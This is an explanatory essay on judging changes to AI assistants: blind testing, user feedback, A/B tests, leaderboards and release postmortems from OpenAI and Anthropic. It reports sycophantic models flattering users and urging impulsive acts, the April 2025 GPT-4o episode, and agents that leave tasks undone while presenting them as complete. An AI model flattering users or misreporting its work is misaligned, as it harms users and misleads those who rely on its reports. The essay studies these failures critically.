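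Blinding, which means hiding from testers which version is which, remedies both problems. For the shortened prompt, a script could show two replies to the same request in random order and reveal which prompt produced each only after everyone has voted. The script could also include a null test, in which both replies in some pairs come from the old prompt, to show how much of the testers' enthusiasm comes from chance differences.

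After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, an anonymous developer set up a website where people could compare it blind with GPT-4o. According to VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs. GPT-4o*, a slight majority of the people who posted their results preferred GPT-5, but many chose GPT-4o. People who choose to take such a test and post their results aren't a fair sample of users, but the test suggests that some people had reasons besides its name for liking GPT-4o's answers.

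Blinding doesn't always work. If a simple classifier can identify which model wrote an answer 80% of the time from its style, an experienced tester may be able to do the same. The team can check by asking testers, after they vote, to guess which version wrote each reply. Comparing paired replies also can't reproduce a long session. To test longer use, the team could give half the staff the old prompt and the other half the new one for a week, then swap them, without telling anyone which prompt they have.

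### Standards that rise over time

Even blind testers' standards can change. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, on pairs of models that stayed the same throughout. Voters could pick a winner, call a tie or say that both answers were bad. For the same pair of models, the share of "both bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. Across fourteen pairs that people judged often in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

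Better models kept coming out during those months, and voters seem to have raised their standards to match. Their choices between two answers were more stable. In 2024, when most of the voting took place, the stronger model in a pair kept winning the same share of the votes in which people picked a winner.

The rise also appeared among repeat voters, so an influx of stricter newcomers can't explain all of it. The evidence has some gaps, because the records identify voters only by network address and don't include what they asked. Chen and colleagues had to use labels for each question's difficulty and content to check that people hadn't begun to ask harder ones.

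Suppose an engineer tried the old prompt in spring and tries the new one in autumn. At the rate seen on Chatbot Arena, the share of replies the engineer rejects would rise by about ten percentage points over those six months, even if the assistant hadn't changed. The engineer should therefore compare the two versions side by side on the same day.

When people grade replies instead of choosing between two, the team can mix in replies from an old version that it keeps unchanged. If the grades for that version fall too, the graders have become stricter. Chen and colleagues removed most of the drift with a similar correction. They used votes on other models to estimate how much stricter people had become, which reduced the average monthly rise for a model from 1.40 points to 0.19.

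### Whose tasks and whose taste

Testers tend to try things they already know how to ask for. Olshansky, who had been using a customised version of GPT-4 every day, tried Llama 3 informally and decided to stay with GPT-4. GPT-4 may well have been the better model, but anyone who has spent months learning to phrase requests for one model will phrase them the same way for another, which gives the familiar model an advantage. An engineer who wrote a new prompt may instead favour the new version, by trying mostly the requests that the prompt was meant to improve.

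The team can avoid this by drawing requests from real conversations before anyone has seen the new replies. *Human evals are outsourced vibe checks* recommends a small, representative set, and says even tens of examples help a lot. It suggests writing down the properties a good output should have, instead of a model answer for each example.

Written criteria also help when testers disagree. *Human evals are outsourced vibe checks* proposes an exercise for companies that pay people to rate outputs. Team leads review each rating in a sample that is about half favourable. The paper predicts that the leads will disagree with the raters and with each other. If so, the company hasn't yet decided what it wants, and more ratings won't help until it does.

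Criteria written beforehand may miss the unexpected faults that a vibe check is useful for finding. So it makes sense to let testers explore freely first, add what they find to the criteria, and then run the blind comparison on requests that nobody used while exploring.

Even with good tasks and criteria, the testers may have different tastes from the users. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people from 22 demographic groups in the US and UK talk with 28 models and compare them. Preferences differed more by age than by any other characteristic the study examined, and a model's rank could change substantially from one age group to another. If most of a company's staff are under 40, they could agree that a new prompt is better when its older users would not.

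To guard against this, the team can recruit users as testers, roughly matching the mix of groups that use the product, and look at each group's preferences separately. More testers won't help with every quality, though. Petrova and colleagues found that people called a tie on trust, ethics and safety in 65% of comparisons, but called an overall tie in only 10%. People may not be able to tell from a conversation whether an assistant deserves their trust, so the team will probably need other tests for that.

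### Feeling faster and being faster

After weeks of use, a tester's overall opinion depends on memory. One brilliant answer or one disaster is easier to remember than forty ordinary replies, so the opinion may reflect a few striking cases more than typical ones. A randomised trial by METR shows how far such an impression can be from measured results, though it can't show whether memorable cases caused the gap.

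For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each. For each task, the researchers chose at random, with even odds, whether to allow AI tools. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers paid them $150 an hour.

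Before each task, the programmers forecast how long it would take with and without AI. At the end of the study, they estimated that AI had cut their working time by 20% on average, but the tasks had actually taken 19% longer with AI.

| | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast, early 2025 | −24% | |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% | |
| Measured, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
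| Measured from August 2025, returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Measured from August 2025, new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The programmers also reported the measured times themselves, task by task, yet their impression of the overall effect was the opposite of what their records showed. No programmer did the same task both with and without AI, so to judge the effect they had to imagine how long each task would otherwise have taken.

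The slowdown applies to a narrow case, in which experts worked on large projects they knew well and fewer than half had used Cursor before. METR (2026) later ran a second study with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first, and more than 800 tasks. In that study, tasks took less time with AI, although both intervals include an effect of zero.

METR doesn't trust these newer figures much either, and thinks the true speedup is probably larger. The pay had fallen to $50 an hour, and some programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20. So the study probably missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most. METR believes AI was speeding programmers up more by early 2026 than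 a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

So the trial is no longer a good guide to whether AI tools save time, but it is still good evidence that skilled people can be wrong about whether a tool speeds up or slows down their own work, even when the effect is sizeable. Changing the wording of a system prompt usually makes much less difference than working with AI instead of without it, and a tester's general impression is unlikely to be more reliable for the smaller difference.

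People still report large gains from AI. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times depending on the question. Seven people answered ten times or more to at least two of the value questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. The sample isn't representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

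METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. METR weakly favours the explanation that they were more accurate because they knew about the earlier trial. But they may also have overcorrected, or AI may help less with the work they do. Telling testers about these biases may therefore change their estimates without making them more accurate.

It is safer for testers to note, as each session ends, whether the assistant did the job, how long the work took and how many times they had to correct it. The team then compares the notes for the two prompts before asking anyone for an overall opinion. If the notes look the same but a tester still thinks the new version is worse, the notes may omit what is bothering the tester, and the team should ask to see the conversations that gave that impression.

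## What user feedback and live experiments measure

Staff who try a new prompt are rarely typical users, and their expectations affect what they notice. Users bring their own problems and usually don't know that anything has changed. A team can learn from the feedback users leave as they use the product, or run a live experiment on them. Both give good evidence of what users clicked, typed or came back for, but people sometimes like and return to a product that does them little good.

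### The signals users leave

Many assistants have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply, but few people press them. *Reading Between the Lines (2025)* followed 372 developers who used a coding assistant called Cider Chat for nine weeks. They rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, and the ratings came from 2% of their conversations.

The replies that people rate may not be typical either. Suppose 95% of the chat assistant's replies satisfy the user, and users rate 0.4% of those but 4% of the bad ones. About a third of all ratings would then be thumbs down, although only 5% of replies were bad. If the team collects ratings for the old and new prompts at the same time, this bias may cancel out in the comparison. It won't if the new prompt changes who rates replies, for example by ending each one with "Did that help?" *Feedback by Design (2026)* cites research describing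 such feedback as noisy and mostly limited to accepting or rejecting a reply.

People more often complain in the conversation itself, by typing something like "this doesn't work". *Reading Between the Lines* scored the sentiment of developers' messages and could assess about 67% of the conversations this way. It had to leave out those in which the user wrote only once, which probably include both people who got a perfect answer and people who gave up. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined two public collections of chats and found that users' later messages often contained negative feedback but rarely positive feedback. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than others, so some users may have been thanking the assistant for doing something it should have refused.

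A product can also show users two replies and ask which is better. OpenAI looks at these votes in its small A/B tests, along with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and usage patterns. Developers choose how often to ask, so votes needn't be as scarce as complaints. But people vote soon after reading, before they have used the reply to cook a recipe or send a letter, for example.

Measuring retention takes no effort from users, because the software logs every visit. *CharacterFlywheel (2026)* describes a chatbot system that measures how regularly people use it (engagement breadth) and how much they use it when they do (engagement depth), but neither measure shows why they came. Li and colleagues predict whether users will return within six hours, and they warn that tuning an assistant to this signal could reward needlessly long conversations. They use their predictions to choose which candidates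 to test on users, but never to decide whether to launch one.

Users' edits are more direct evidence of how useful the output was. Cursor tracks how much of its agent's code users keep, and a team whose product writes letters could do the same. But someone in a hurry may keep a poor letter, and someone else may rewrite a good one to sound more like themselves. Abandoned tasks are just as ambiguous, since a user who closes the window halfway through may have given up or already found the answer. If people copy the text into another program, the team can't see the edits or the result.

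### How an A/B test works

In an A/B test of the two prompts, the software randomly assigns each user to the old or the new one and keeps them on it. It assigns users rather than conversations because if someone saw both prompts and then left, the team couldn't tell which one had made them leave.

Before seeing any results, the team chooses the metric it will use to decide whether to release. Say this is the share of users who come back the following week, currently 40%. The team also picks a few guardrails, which are measures that mustn't get worse, such as the rate of complaints.

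Next, the team sets the size and length of the test. At the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, detecting a change of one percentage point from a baseline of 40% takes about 37,600 users in each group. Tests usually run for whole weeks because people ask for different things at weekends.

Finally, the team applies a rule that it set in advance, such as shipping the shorter prompt if the 95% confidence interval rules out a drop of more than one point. It shouldn't check the results every day and stop as soon as they look significant, unless it uses a method designed for repeated checks. With a standard test, ten evenly spaced checks raise the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 19%.

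Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything except the prompt, including things nobody measured. An outage or a school holiday affects both groups. If the groups differ by more than chance would explain, the prompt caused the difference. A suite or a vibe check can't provide this evidence, because neither measures what users do.

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations (2026)* describes a feature that explains why a service recommends a title to watch. An LLM judge that agreed well with people rated the explanations highly. This showed that the explanations were good, but not that viewers were better off with them, so the team that built the feature compared explanations with no explanations for five weeks among tens of millions of members. With explanations, members shifted their viewing towards unfamiliar titles by 0.2%, and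 sessions in which they found something to play rose by 0.3%.

An A/B test is strong evidence only about the metrics it measures. If 41% of users return with a new prompt and 40% with the old one, the extra users may have returned because the assistant solved their problem or because it told them they were right.

### How much traffic a test needs

An experiment on a product with few users can detect only large effects. The table shows the smallest change from 40% retention that a test has an 80% chance of detecting.

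| Users in each group | Smallest detectable change |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.1 points |
| 10,000 | 1.9 points |
| 100,000 | 0.6 points |
| 1 million | 0.2 points |
| 10 million | 0.06 points |

With 1,000 users in each group, the team would miss a five-point drop more than a third of the time.

Large companies look for much smaller effects. *SWIM (2026)* reports a test of a new ranking system on Kuaishou, a video app with more than 400 million daily users. The test ran on 5% of the traffic for seven days, and the new system raised retention by 0.048%, with a 95% interval from 0.01% to 0.09%. Few changes to a chat assistant's prompt would have an effect large enough for a start-up to measure this way. A start-up can reserve A/B tests for big changes, or choose a metric that a prompt edit should affect more directly, such as how often users ask for a shorter answer.

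### What a short test misses

People may use a new feature more at first just because it is new. To check for this novelty effect, a team can plot the difference between the groups day by day. *VCG (2026)* did this when testing a new way of choosing videos for online shoppers. Over four weeks, the measure of viewers getting halfway through a video rose by 50% (interval 22% to 78%), and the advantage didn't fade. Novelty can also work against a change when regular users miss the old version. To check for this, a team can look separately at people who joined during the test, since they never used the old version.

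Slow harms are harder to detect. Suppose the shorter prompt makes the assistant write students' essays instead of helping them practise. The students may come back every week until they fail an exam. A team that uses weekly retention to predict long-term benefit assumes that anything that affects the benefit also affects retention, which isn't true here. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing (2026)* points out that this kind of inference is difficult even with real users. If a team simulates users with language models, it also has to assume that the simulated clicks match real ones. The team can keep a small group on the old prompt for several months to catch slow harms, but it still has to find out how its users fared outside the product.

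Rare harms barely change an average. If the assistant gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation in 10,000 and the new prompt doubles that rate, the team needs about 235,000 conversations in each group to detect the difference. Somebody also has to recognise the dangerous advice, because the user may have thanked the assistant for it. Averages can also hide harms or benefits to a small group of users. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method could discard a version that helps an underrepresented group but hardly changes overall engagement.

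### What people reward

Running a live experiment on more traffic won't help if users prefer replies that are bad for them. Much of the research on this concerns sycophancy, the tendency of language models to flatter people or agree with them when they are wrong.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) investigated whether sycophancy originates in the human judgements that companies use to train assistants. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from a dataset in which people had picked the more helpful one. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful. A statistical model then used these features to predict people's choices, and was right for 71.3% of pairs it hadn't seen. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed the probability of a reply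 being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also tended to prefer truthful replies.

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and had a model write convincing replies that agreed with each one. Crowdworkers compared these with replies that explained the error. They usually preferred the truthful reply, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. The researchers made the test deliberately severe by picking the most persuasive of 4,096 attempts at each agreeing reply and not letting the workers look anything up. But the workers didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, and a user who did might like the agreeing reply more.

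Users are often right, so agreeing with them isn't always a fault. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated appropriate from inappropriate agreement by using a language model to label whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each reply validated it. The model's judgements of whether agreement was inappropriate matched the majority view of human labellers in 92% of test cases. The table compares the replies people preferred with the ones they rejected in three datasets.

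| Dataset | Preferred reply more validating | Equally validating | Less validating |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (public votes) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The overall preference for validation is weak, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter. But in Chatbot Arena, when a user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, the more validating reply won 23.4 percentage points more often than it lost. In Community Alignment, the more validating reply to such claims lost slightly more often than it won. The datasets differ in their users, questions and instructions, so how a company asks for feedback may affect whether that feedback favors flattery.

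A team's own suite may also understate sycophancy. Across 14 models, adding a user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. If a chat assistant remembers its users but the suite's stored tasks omit those memories, the suite will test a less sycophantic product than the one people use.

A preference for flattering replies matters mainly if those replies do harm. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested their effects in three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In two experiments, people imagined being in a dispute in which an online community had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had set up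 the chatbot to either endorse or disapprove of what the person had done.

In the live chats, people who got the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again. A team relying on ratings or return visits in an A/B test would probably have picked this chatbot. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI (2026)* cites another study in which people trusted sycophantic models more and thought them less biased.

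The experiments don't show that people would prefer flattery to neutral advice, because the only alternative to the flattering chatbot was a disapproving one. They also measured what people intended after a single session, not whether they came back or apologised. Nobody knows who was right in the real conflicts, so some people may have been right not to apologise. In the 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues explain that they deliberately asked about ambiguous situations. The evidence of harm is clearer in the imagined disputes, where outsiders had judged the person to be wrong and willingness to make amends fell by 21% and 28%.

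A warm, human-like tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, so a team can't fix sycophancy by making the assistant sound more formal. But people who saw the adviser as more objective were swayed more by its flattery, and many described the sycophantic chatbots as "objective" or "honest".

### Whether A/B tests select for models that keep users

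These findings support a more general worry that A/B tests can favour behaviour that brings people back without helping them, such as agreeing with them, ending every reply with a new question or guessing instead of admitting ignorance. The assistant might also recommend a paid upgrade when a competitor offers the same feature free. An update to a model or its prompt can introduce such habits by accident. If a company ships only the updates that raise retention, these habits could accumulate over many releases.

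This assumes that retention decides what ships. That seems mostly true of the character chatbots in *CharacterFlywheel*, where the company ran an A/B test on every model update and used engagement as the main sign of success. It is less clear for general assistants, since OpenAI also weighs evaluation suites and expert opinion, and Li and colleagues rule out using their engagement score to approve a launch. Most companies don't publish their decision rules.

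The argument also assumes that hooks work. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that flattery makes people want to return, at least in the short run. Other hooks may backfire. Users get tired of an assistant that keeps offering to do something else, and people who follow bad advice may eventually leave.

Even if hooks do work, selection will favour them over helpfulness only if they vary more from one candidate to the next. Suppose each candidate changes retention through two independent effects, one from helpfulness and one from hooks, and the test adds random error. All three follow bell curves centred on zero. If the company ships every candidate with a positive result, the average gain from hooks in a shipped update is

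0.8 × σ_K² / √(σ_H² + σ_K² + σ_E²)

where σ_H, σ_K and σ_E are the standard deviations of the helpfulness effect, the hook effect and the error. The gain from helpfulness is the same with σ_H² on top. If σ_H is 0.1 points, σ_K is 0.2 and σ_E is 0.3, twenty shipped updates gain about 1.7 points of retention from hooks and 0.4 from helpfulness. Noisier tests slow both gains but leave the ratio at four to one. If the first two figures were swapped, helpfulness would gain four times as much as hooks.

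Nobody has published these figures for a real assistant. Hooks plausibly vary more in a mature product, because adding a follow-up question to every reply is easier than making the replies more accurate. But each A/B test gives the company little more than a yes or no. Training on user ratings, as OpenAI did with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for GPT-4o, uses far more yes-or-no answers and can change a model much faster.

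The team with the shortened prompt can guard against hooks by measuring them directly. It could count how often each version agrees with a false claim or ends a reply with an unneeded offer, and treat a rise in either as a reason not to ship, even if retention improves.

### How votes become a leaderboard

The same preferences affect public leaderboards that rank models by popular vote. The best known is Chatbot Arena, whose operator, LMArena, renamed itself Arena in early 2026.

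Counting wins would be unfair, because some models face stronger opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a rating R and predicts that A will beat B with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A model is expected to win 50% of the time against one with an equal rating, and 64% of the time against one rated 100 points lower. Software finds the ratings that make the actual votes most likely. Two models can be compared even if they have never met, because if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the ratings imply that A would beat C. That can be wrong if A is better at code and C is better at poetry, so the ratings depend on what visitors ask.

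Voters also respond to length and formatting. To correct for this, Arena can include the difference in style between the two replies in its rating formula and estimate how much it affects votes. The ratings then show roughly how the models would compare if their replies had the same style. This can overcorrect if a longer reply won because it contained more useful information. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* notes that style affects votes differently when models search the web, so the search leaderboard has left out the correction by default since August 2025.

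In May 2026 Arena began to count votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. It found that voters favoured the reply on the left, and that models had an advantage when a model from the same company had written the earlier replies. Arena corrected for both biases in the same way. Such corrections work only for biases that someone has thought to measure. Correcting for flattery would require a reliable way to identify flattering replies, and LMArena has worked on separating tone and emotional appeal from other reasons for a vote.

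### The dispute over Llama 4

In April 2025 it emerged that the version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena's leaderboard was not the one people could download. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the leaderboard version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena then added the downloadable version and published more than 2,000 of the comparisons.

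Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before the Llama 4 release. The researchers audited about 2 million comparisons and argued that a company gets too high a rating if it tests many variants and publishes only the best score. Several of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

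To demonstrate this, they entered two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct but doesn't answer the objection, because a company that can choose among noisy scores will tend to choose a lucky one. The intervals imply a standard error of about 11 points. If 27 identical variants each had a standard error of that size, the highest score would be about 22 points too high on average, enough to raise that variant's predicted win rate against an equal model from 50% to 53%.

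Singh and colleagues' simulation gave larger gains, but the paper's figures are inconsistent (about 100 points for 10 variants in one place, about 50 points for 20 in another). LMArena objected that the size of the gain depends on a spread the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and said the gain disappears as new votes come in.

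New votes remove the luck, but private testing still lets a company find the variant that voters like most. LMArena considers this a benefit, since a good benchmark should help companies identify their best models. That is true only if voters reward quality, and the results on invalid moral claims suggest that they sometimes reward flattery instead. Willison complained that LMArena's initial response skipped the most interesting point, that companies could withdraw variants without anyone seeing their scores.

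The two sides also disagreed about who benefits from the site's data. Singh and colleagues estimated that 61.4% of it went to companies with proprietary models. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open-source models and put open models at 40.9%. Most of this gap arises because Singh and colleagues counted fully open-source models separately from those that developers release for download without all the training details. Together, the two groups received 38.6%.

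Arena data can be valuable for training. When Singh and colleagues raised its share of a model's training data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an LLM judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes.

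LMArena said any company could test variants and its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It also promised to state explicitly that companies may test several at once, which suggests the policy hadn't made this clear.

Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets companies test several variants of a model anonymously, see the results privately and withdraw variants. If a company releases a model after such a test, Arena marks the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. Arena also shares the conversations from these tests with the company. The policy therefore addresses scores inflated by luck, but companies can still tune models to voters' tastes without publishing the scores of rejected variants.

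### From votes to behaviour

In June 2026 Arena launched a leaderboard that compares agents by how their sessions with users go, rather than by asking users to choose between two replies. Arena assigns a model at random to each session, as in an A/B test with many versions. At launch the leaderboard combined five signals, including whether users approved the result, whether they praised or complained about it, and whether the agent fixed its mistakes when corrected. The site handled 160,480 agent tasks in one week, so it can collect far more evidence than one company's testers could.

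Signals from user behaviour also have faults. Arena's score for responding to corrections originally counted only what happened after a user pointed out a mistake. An agent that made more mistakes therefore had more chances to score, and one that made none earned no credit. Arena changed the formula in September 2026 to count every turn it could judge. A team that tracks how many complaints its assistant resolves could make the same error.

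User feedback also misses problems that users don't notice. Arena found that agents occasionally left part of a job undone but presented it as complete, which Arena calls "bluffing". A user who believes the job is complete will press approve. In October 2026 Arena added a separate leaderboard, the Alignment Index, for failures of this kind and actions the user hadn't authorised.

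## Three releases where the signals disagreed

A company that uses suites, staff judgement and live data together sometimes has to decide which to believe when they disagree. OpenAI and Anthropic have described three such episodes in detail. OpenAI released a flattering version of GPT-4o that had done well in OpenAI's suites and with users, although some of the company's testers had doubts. Anthropic twice spent weeks tracking down faults that users were complaining about but its own tests didn't show.

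### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trains the models in ChatGPT partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals measure things such as whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it more recent data.

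Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The offline evaluations of the finished update generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. But none of OpenAI's pre-release evaluations measured sycophancy. The company's published principles discourage flattery, staff had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. None of that work was yet part of the release process. OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly tested whether the model would help a malicious user.

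The A/B tests also favoured the update. However, OpenAI judges these tests partly by users' ratings, and it had just trained the model to get higher ratings. The update was likely to do well on that measure whether or not it helped people more, so the tests were a weaker check than they appeared.

The expert testers who felt the model was slightly off hadn't identified the problem as sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI therefore had to weigh good results from evaluation suites and users against a vague unease among some of its staff. It shipped the update because of the positive signals from users. It expected the change to be fairly subtle and didn't announce it in advance.

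The release began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and reached everyone the next day. The new version flattered people. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which OpenAI says can raise concerns about mental health and risky behaviour. By Sunday, the company had concluded from usage data and feedback that something was wrong. It edited the system prompt that night to reduce the effect, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI doesn't estimate how many people the update harmed.

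OpenAI concluded that shipping had been "the wrong call". Its suites weren't broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy, and its A/B tests lacked the signals to show it. The company promised to add sycophancy tests and give hands-on testing more weight. It also committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception or a bad personality, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good.

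The case is weaker evidence for trusting judgement over scores than it looks. How much a tester's unease should count depends on how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out well, and OpenAI doesn't report this. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty ones. If they also feel uneasy about 40% of the good ones, an update that makes them uneasy has only an 18% chance of a serious fault. If they feel uneasy about just 10% of the good ones, the chance is 47%. Even an 18% chance could justify a few days' delay to find out what is bothering the testers, but not abandoning every update they dislike.

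### Anthropic's infrastructure faults of August and September 2025

A few months later, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the decline to three faults in the software and servers that run the models, not in the models.

The first fault began on 5 August, when the system started sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, which were set up for a coming version that could take in much longer texts. On 29 August, engineers accidentally made the problem worse with a routine change to the way the system shares work among servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers.

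Once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the conversation tended to go there too, so one person could get a whole conversation of poor replies while a colleague noticed nothing. The fault was also much rarer for customers who used Claude through other companies, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

On 25 August, a configuration error on some servers began giving high probabilities to tokens that should almost never appear. A few people who wrote in English got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters, and some code came back with obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the configuration change on 2 September.

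The third fault was in how the software picks each token. It used a fast approximation to find the most likely tokens, and for some batch sizes the approximation returned completely wrong ones. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this bug until late August, when engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause. The bug was hard to reproduce because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the result.

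Anthropic normally checked such changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics. Engineers also made spot checks and released changes to small groups first, according to Anthropic. But the evaluations didn't show the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. An agent that writes a syntax error may run the program, see the error message and correct the code. A suite that grades only the finished program will record a success, even though the user watched a slower and messier session.

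The share of affected requests also made the routing fault hard to detect. Suppose a misrouted request was 30 percentage points less likely to get a good reply. With 0.8% of requests affected, the average success rate would fall by about a quarter of a point, far too little for a suite of a few hundred tasks to detect. With 16% affected, it would fall by nearly 5 points, but only a suite running on the live servers during that hour would record the full drop. Anthropic has since said that it will run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users.

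Users noticed because the bad replies were concentrated in their conversations. By late August, developers were sharing examples on Reddit, X and YouTube, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Some guessed that the company was throttling the service or had quietly changed the models. Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. If so, these users had noticed a real decline in Claude but guessed the wrong cause.

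The company received complaints from early August but at first couldn't distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. When negative reports jumped on 29 August, staff didn't immediately connect them with that day's routine server change. The three faults overlapped and produced different symptoms at different rates, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause.

Privacy rules also slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic limits when and how its engineers can read conversations, especially those that users haven't reported as feedback. These limits protect users, but they also kept engineers from examining many of the bad replies they needed to see. A thumbs-down could therefore give engineers an example to investigate, as well as adding to a count.

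Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, credits detailed user reports with helping to find and isolate the bugs. User reports also showed that the token-picking bug had probably affected another model, Claude Opus 3. Anthropic reversed the change for that model on 12 September, eight days after reversing it for Claude Haiku 3.5.

Not everyone thought better evaluations were the main remedy. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the developer Mike Hearn, who was struck by an apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of code against known correct results. Hearn has a point about the token-picking bug, because a program can check whether code has found the most likely tokens without judging any prose. Anthropic did add a direct check of this sort for unexpected characters in replies.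 However, a unit test might have missed the token-picking bug, which appeared only when particular operations ran before or after the faulty code.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

The following spring, users complained for weeks that Claude Code had become forgetful, repetitive and less intelligent. Anthropic eventually found three separate causes. Each affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline.

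The first was a deliberate change to Claude Code's effort setting, which controls how long the model reasons and was set to high by default. Some users complained that the model reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's internal evaluations, medium effort gave slightly worse results on most tasks but took much less time. Anthropic made medium the default on 4 March and explained why in a message inside the product.

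Users soon reported that the tool felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more prominent so that people could change it back, but most stayed on medium. People often leave a default alone because they don't know about it or don't connect it with the problem, so this was weak evidence that users were happy with medium. After more complaints, Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April and called the earlier change "the wrong tradeoff". The suite had correctly shown a small loss of quality, but staff had misjudged how much it would matter to users compared with the time saved.

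The second cause was a bug. Claude normally keeps a record of its reasoning during a session so it can check why it made earlier edits. On 26 March, Anthropic shipped a change to discard old reasoning when a user returned after more than an hour away, to make resuming cheaper. This should have happened once, but the program discarded reasoning again on every turn for the rest of the session, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach. Anthropic believes the bug also explains why some people were using up their allowance unusually fast, a complaint that had seemed unrelated.

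The change had passed human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and dogfooding. It caused a bug only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, which a stored task would rarely include. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to find. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers, and the other hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tried the version that customers had. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week, and Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

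The third cause was the system prompt's length limit, which had passed several weeks of internal testing. It limited Claude to 25 words of text between tool calls and 100 words in final responses, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic added it on 16 April, alongside the new Claude Opus 4.7, which tended to be wordy.

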